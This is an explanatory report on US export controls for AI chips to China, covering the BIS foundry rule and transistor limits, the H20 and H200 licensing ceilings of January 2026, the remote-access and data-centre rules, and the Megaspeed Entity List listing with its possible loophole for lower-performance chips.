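The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was also concerned that a company designing a chip could understate its performance to the foundry making it, and that the foundry might have no way to check. In its January 2025 rule, BIS (2025) explained that contracts could prevent foundries from analysing a customer's design files, and that performance is hard to judge even with the files. A customer could also order dies that looked harmless and have another company combine them into a controlled product.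 According to IFP, Huawei had obtained more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies.

BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of packages with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the thresholds.

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that ECCN 3A090 covers the chip. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

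1. **A trusted designer.** BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Other designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries could qualify temporarily if the foundry reported on them to BIS.
2. **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
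3. **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC, ASE and Amkor, gives the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS chose these criteria because companies in the supply chain can check them. A foundry knows which process it used, and the packaging company knows how many dies it put into each package. Counting the dies together prevents a customer from evading the limit by splitting a large chip into several smaller ones.

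The rule defines a die's transistor count as:

transistor count = transistors that the process can fit per mm² × die area in mm²

Fuses change neither number, and the formula would count even area the designer left empty. The H100's die has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², or about 98 million per mm². At that density, a package reaches 30 billion transistors with 305 mm² of silicon. The real limit on area is probably lower, because the formula uses the maximum density the process allows, which few designs achieve across the whole die.

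An H20 therefore has far too many transistors for the second and third routes, although its TPP is low enough for export. Nvidia can still use the first route, because BIS accepts an approved designer's statement of TPP and performance density. A company headquartered in China cannot become an approved designer. If it designed a chip like the H20, with a large die and most of the cores fused off, the foundry would have to presume that the chip needed a licence, even if the fuses kept its TPP as low as the H20's.

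The presumption had the widest effect when BIS issued the rule, because BIS had just announced a licence requirement for advanced chips in every country. After BIS stopped enforcing that requirement in May 2025, the presumption mattered mainly for shipments to countries under the older controls.

### The dispute over shifting thresholds

Nvidia argues that frequent changes to export rules make it risky to invest in American chips. A new product may fall under new controls by the time it is ready, as the H20 did, leaving its maker with unsold stock. Nvidia says this helps foreign competitors, because US controls are less likely to restrict their chips and customers prefer a supplier they can rely on.

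The government revises the limits because technology changes and companies design products around the old numbers. BIS revised its thresholds in 2023 because chips outside the first rule were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones, and the H20 raised a similar problem with decode. IFP points out that BIS had set the thresholds when running models was a much smaller part of AI development. By 2025, developers were using large amounts of decode for reinforcement learning, generating training data and running models that reason at length before answering.

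Nvidia also had some warning, since Raimondo had announced at least annual updates to the export rules, but it built up billions of dollars of H20 stock. That decision may well have paid off, since H20 sales in early 2025 alone slightly exceeded the entire charge.

A more specific complaint is that the H20 requirement included no grace period for selling existing stock. When BIS issued the foundry rule, it gave companies 15 days to comply and let shipments already on their way arrive until early March. If Nvidia could have shipped the remaining $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter, at about $12,000 per chip, China would have received roughly 200,000 more of them. Their combined TPP would have equaled that of about 31,000 H100s, and for much decode work they would have matched a far larger number of H100s.

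Advance notice also gives buyers time to stockpile. According to IFP, plans for controls on HBM leaked nearly six months before the controls took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply. Governments therefore have a strong reason to impose controls without warning, even though this increases the chipmaker's losses.

BIS could announce the foundry rule's 2027 and 2029 increases in transistor limits years ahead because ordinary chips gain transistors at a fairly predictable rate. The H20 requirement would have been much harder to schedule because it followed a change in how developers use chips.

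## Case-by-case licences in 2026 and the remaining role of performance limits

On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, without disabling any of it, if the US government received a 25% fee. AMD could sell its MI325X on the same terms, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 is far above the upper threshold in ECCN 3A090, so every sale needs a licence. Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell the much slower H20 in any quantity, but for the H200 the US government decides who may buy it, how many they may have and what they may use it for.

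### The ceilings in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. It left the thresholds in ECCN 3A090 alone and changed how officials judge applications for chips above them. They had previously presumed against approval for China. They now consider each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions and the chip is below both of these ceilings:

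- a TPP of 21,000
- a total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second

A chip that reaches either ceiling still faces a presumption of denial. The table compares four chips with the ceilings. The figures for the MI325X and Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 come from the makers' published specifications.

| | TPP | Share of TPP ceiling | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of memory ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
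| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | over 99% | 6,000 | 92% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

BIS probably set the TPP ceiling to fit the MI325X, which the rule names as an example alongside the H200.

To qualify under the January 2026 rule, a chip must meet both limits, whereas slowing the links was enough to escape the October 2022 rule. The 2026 rule does not limit performance density or link speed, although the exporter must report the link speed.

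Unlocking matters much less for a chip like the H200 than for the H20. The H200 has the same die as the H100, with 132 of its 144 SMs enabled. If an owner somehow restored the other twelve, TPP would rise by 9% to about 17,300, which is still under the ceiling. Fully unlocking an H20 could increase its compute more than sixfold.

### Conditions on quantity, buyers and use

The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

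- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product as US customers have received.
- The sale will not delay US orders or use foundry capacity needed for similar or better chips for US users.
- No military or intelligence user will get the chips or remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its customers, and BIS has a list of planned remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
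- A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

BIS expresses the 50% limit as units of product in its explanation, but as total TPP in the regulation itself. For a single model the two measures are equivalent, because every chip has the same TPP. The count starts with the first commercial US shipment, so China's allowance grows as American customers buy more.

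This condition makes it almost pointless to design a chip for China under the January rule. If Nvidia disabled two of the B200's eight memory stacks and 42% of its compute, the chip would have a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, just under both ceilings. But the regulation identifies a product by its TPP, memory, links and power consumption, so it would probably count as a new product. Its allowance would be half of its US sales, which would be zero. BIS's summary also restricts the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

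For an H200, the laboratory has the fairly simple job of confirming that compute, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed are no higher than the exporter stated. For a heavily reduced chip, it would also have to find out whether new firmware could make the chip faster, which a speed test cannot show.

The policy covers only exports from the United States. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the government raised tariffs on semiconductors in the same performance range at the same time. The government probably collects the 25% through this tariff, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports.

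### What a memory ceiling corrects

TPP ignores memory, which is why the H100 and H200 have the same rating. With a ceiling on TPP alone, a maker could disable 45% of a B200's compute and keep all of its memory bandwidth. The difference would show up in decode. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model with one user, reading the 70 GB of parameters for each token takes:

| | TPP | Time to read the parameters |
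|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 17.5 ms |
| H200 | 15,832 | 14.6 ms |
| Chip at the memory ceiling | under 21,000 | 10.8 ms |
| B200 with 45% of its compute disabled | 19,800 | 8.8 ms |

The reduced B200 would have only 25% more TPP than the H200 but could produce tokens up to 67% faster. It is ineligible for case-by-case licensing because it exceeds the memory limit.

The correction is only partial, because BIS added memory bandwidth to the test for a favourable review but left the test for needing a licence unchanged. The thresholds in ECCN 3A090 still depend on TPP and die area. Nvidia cannot sell the H20 freely because of a separate requirement that the government imposed in April 2025.

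### The first deliveries

China was as much of an obstacle to H200 exports as the United States. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already described China as "rejecting" the chip when BIS released the rule in January (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

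The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks, and that a few other Chinese companies might soon get similar shipments. China was also approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

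It is unclear where those chips could go. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but the January rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

Total compute gives a better idea of the scale than the number of chips:

| | Chips | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20s ordered by three Chinese companies in early 2025 | 1,300,000 | 3.1 billion |
| Full H200 allowance of ByteDance and Tencent | 200,000 | 3.2 billion |
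| H200s delivered to them by August 2026 | 20,000 | 0.3 billion |

If ByteDance and Tencent received all the chips the US had licensed, they would get about as much compute as the H20 orders would have provided, with less than a sixth as many chips. However, the H20s would have had 5.4 times the total memory bandwidth, making them far more useful for much decode work.

### The dispute over the H200

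IFP, which had pressed for limits on the H20, also opposed selling the H200. In December 2025 it estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. H200 exports could reduce that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because the result depends heavily on how many chips China buys and which number format is used to compare the chips.

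In a BIS press release, Kessler argued that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" if the government controlled the conditions. Developers who use Nvidia's chips usually write software for CUDA, the company's programming platform, and moving to a Chinese chip means rewriting and retesting much of it. Sales to China also bring Nvidia money that would otherwise go to competitors such as Huawei, and which it can spend on research.

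China's government wants its companies to switch to Chinese chips, which weakens the argument that selling them H200s will keep them on CUDA. James concluded in August that the H200 had arrived too late because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. Buying H200s to cover a temporary shortage does little to keep a company on CUDA if the government expects it to move to Huawei as soon as it can.

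The feared loss and the hoped-for benefit have had little chance to appear so far, because the 20,000 chips delivered by August are few compared with the 4.6 million AI accelerators that CSIS expected China to have by the end of 2025.

Even a small national total of H200s can support a large training run if one company holds the chips in one place. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek reached on its H800s, 10,000 H200s would finish the main phase of V3's training in about 11 days instead of 54.

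### Controls on location, customers and remote access

Once a full-speed chip is abroad, its hardware does not limit a buyer who breaks the terms of the licence, so the government has to know where the chip is and who uses it.

As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or that someone had tampered with it. One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Location checks would not slow the chip down, unlike the licensed limits that researchers have proposed.

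A chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip can stay in the Malaysian data centre named in its licence while a company in China trains a model on it over the internet. Chinese companies can also set up subsidiaries abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that exporters need a licence to supply such subsidiaries, wherever they are, a requirement that dates from November 2023.

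In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to rented computing power. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to supply Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

That limit still allows 758 H200s or 333 B200s. If each chip ran as fast as DeepSeek's did, 758 H200s would complete the main phase of V3's training in about 146 days.

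Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together the compute of "linked data centers", meaning those that share resources and work as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster across several buildings. The definition may not cover a customer who rents a smaller amount from each of several unrelated operators and combines the results. Training methods that exchange data only occasionally would make such an arrangement easier.

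The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses the chips after buying them. Operators that were already over the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. But the same GPUs can switch from running a recommender system to training a language model, so operators will need to know what their customers are doing as well as who they are.

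BIS added a simpler control for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there, unless the recipient belongs to a US company and the exporter reports the sale.

### Where reduced chips still matter

All these controls apply to chips that the thresholds in ECCN 3A090 define as advanced. A maker that keeps a chip below them can usually sell it to China without a US laboratory test, a limit on quantity or a list of remote users. This makes Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 and other compliant cards useful, although they are no substitute for an H200 in large-scale training. An H200 has at least 6.6 times the compute of any single-die data-centre card below the thresholds, and at least 3.3 times that of a card exempted because it is not meant for data centres.

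US permission does not guarantee a market for these cards. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia had made for China.

Chips made only for running models are probably where a reduced design could still achieve the most. Some of them do without HBM and keep the model in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor's own die. The first chip from Groq, a company whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, has 230 MB of SRAM and reads it at about 80 terabytes per second, more than sixteen times the H200's memory bandwidth. It performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of about 725 mm²:

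TPP = 750 × 8 = 6,000

performance density = 6,000 ÷ 725 ≈ 8.3

The chip is over the upper threshold, so it needs a licence for China. But its SRAM does not count towards total DRAM bandwidth. If the maker cut the chip's compute to a TPP of 2,300 and left the SRAM unchanged, its performance density would fall to just under 3.2 and it would need no licence under ECCN 3A090. Decode speed would fall by much less than the 62% cut in compute.

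This would be an expensive way to run a large model. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example would fill more than 300 such chips, and the links between the chips would become important. The government could also impose a special requirement, as it did for the H20. Still, neither the 2023 thresholds nor the 2026 memory ceiling directly limits this kind of speed.

Chips below the thresholds also make it harder to act against individual companies. On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed company with anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume against granting one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that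 any had occurred. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. One of the other six is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reported that the listing barred Megaspeed from buying US-made semiconductors. But Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. BIS often controls foreign-made products through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology. Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, an export control analyst, believes the listing has no effect on shipments of Nvidia chips because BIS did not apply that rule to Megaspeed. McGuire added that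 BIS had applied it to every Chinese company it listed over access to AI chips.

McGuire may have overstated the gap. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items that applies worldwide. US export rules, and therefore the listing, would then cover chips above the thresholds wherever they were made. These chips also need a licence for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand under controls BIS had introduced a few days earlier. The gap would be limited to chips below the thresholds, which fits the headline of Shilov (2026), *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

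If this reading is right, a supplier in Taiwan could still send cards like the L20, which has a TPP of 1,912, to Megaspeed without a licence. The remote-access limit might not cover these cards either, because Morrison Foerster lists only items in ECCN 3A090 and related entries as covered. A data centre with 100,000 L20s would have a total TPP of 191 million, almost 16 times the threshold at which the limit applies to advanced chips. It would be inefficient for training a large model but could run smaller models for many users.
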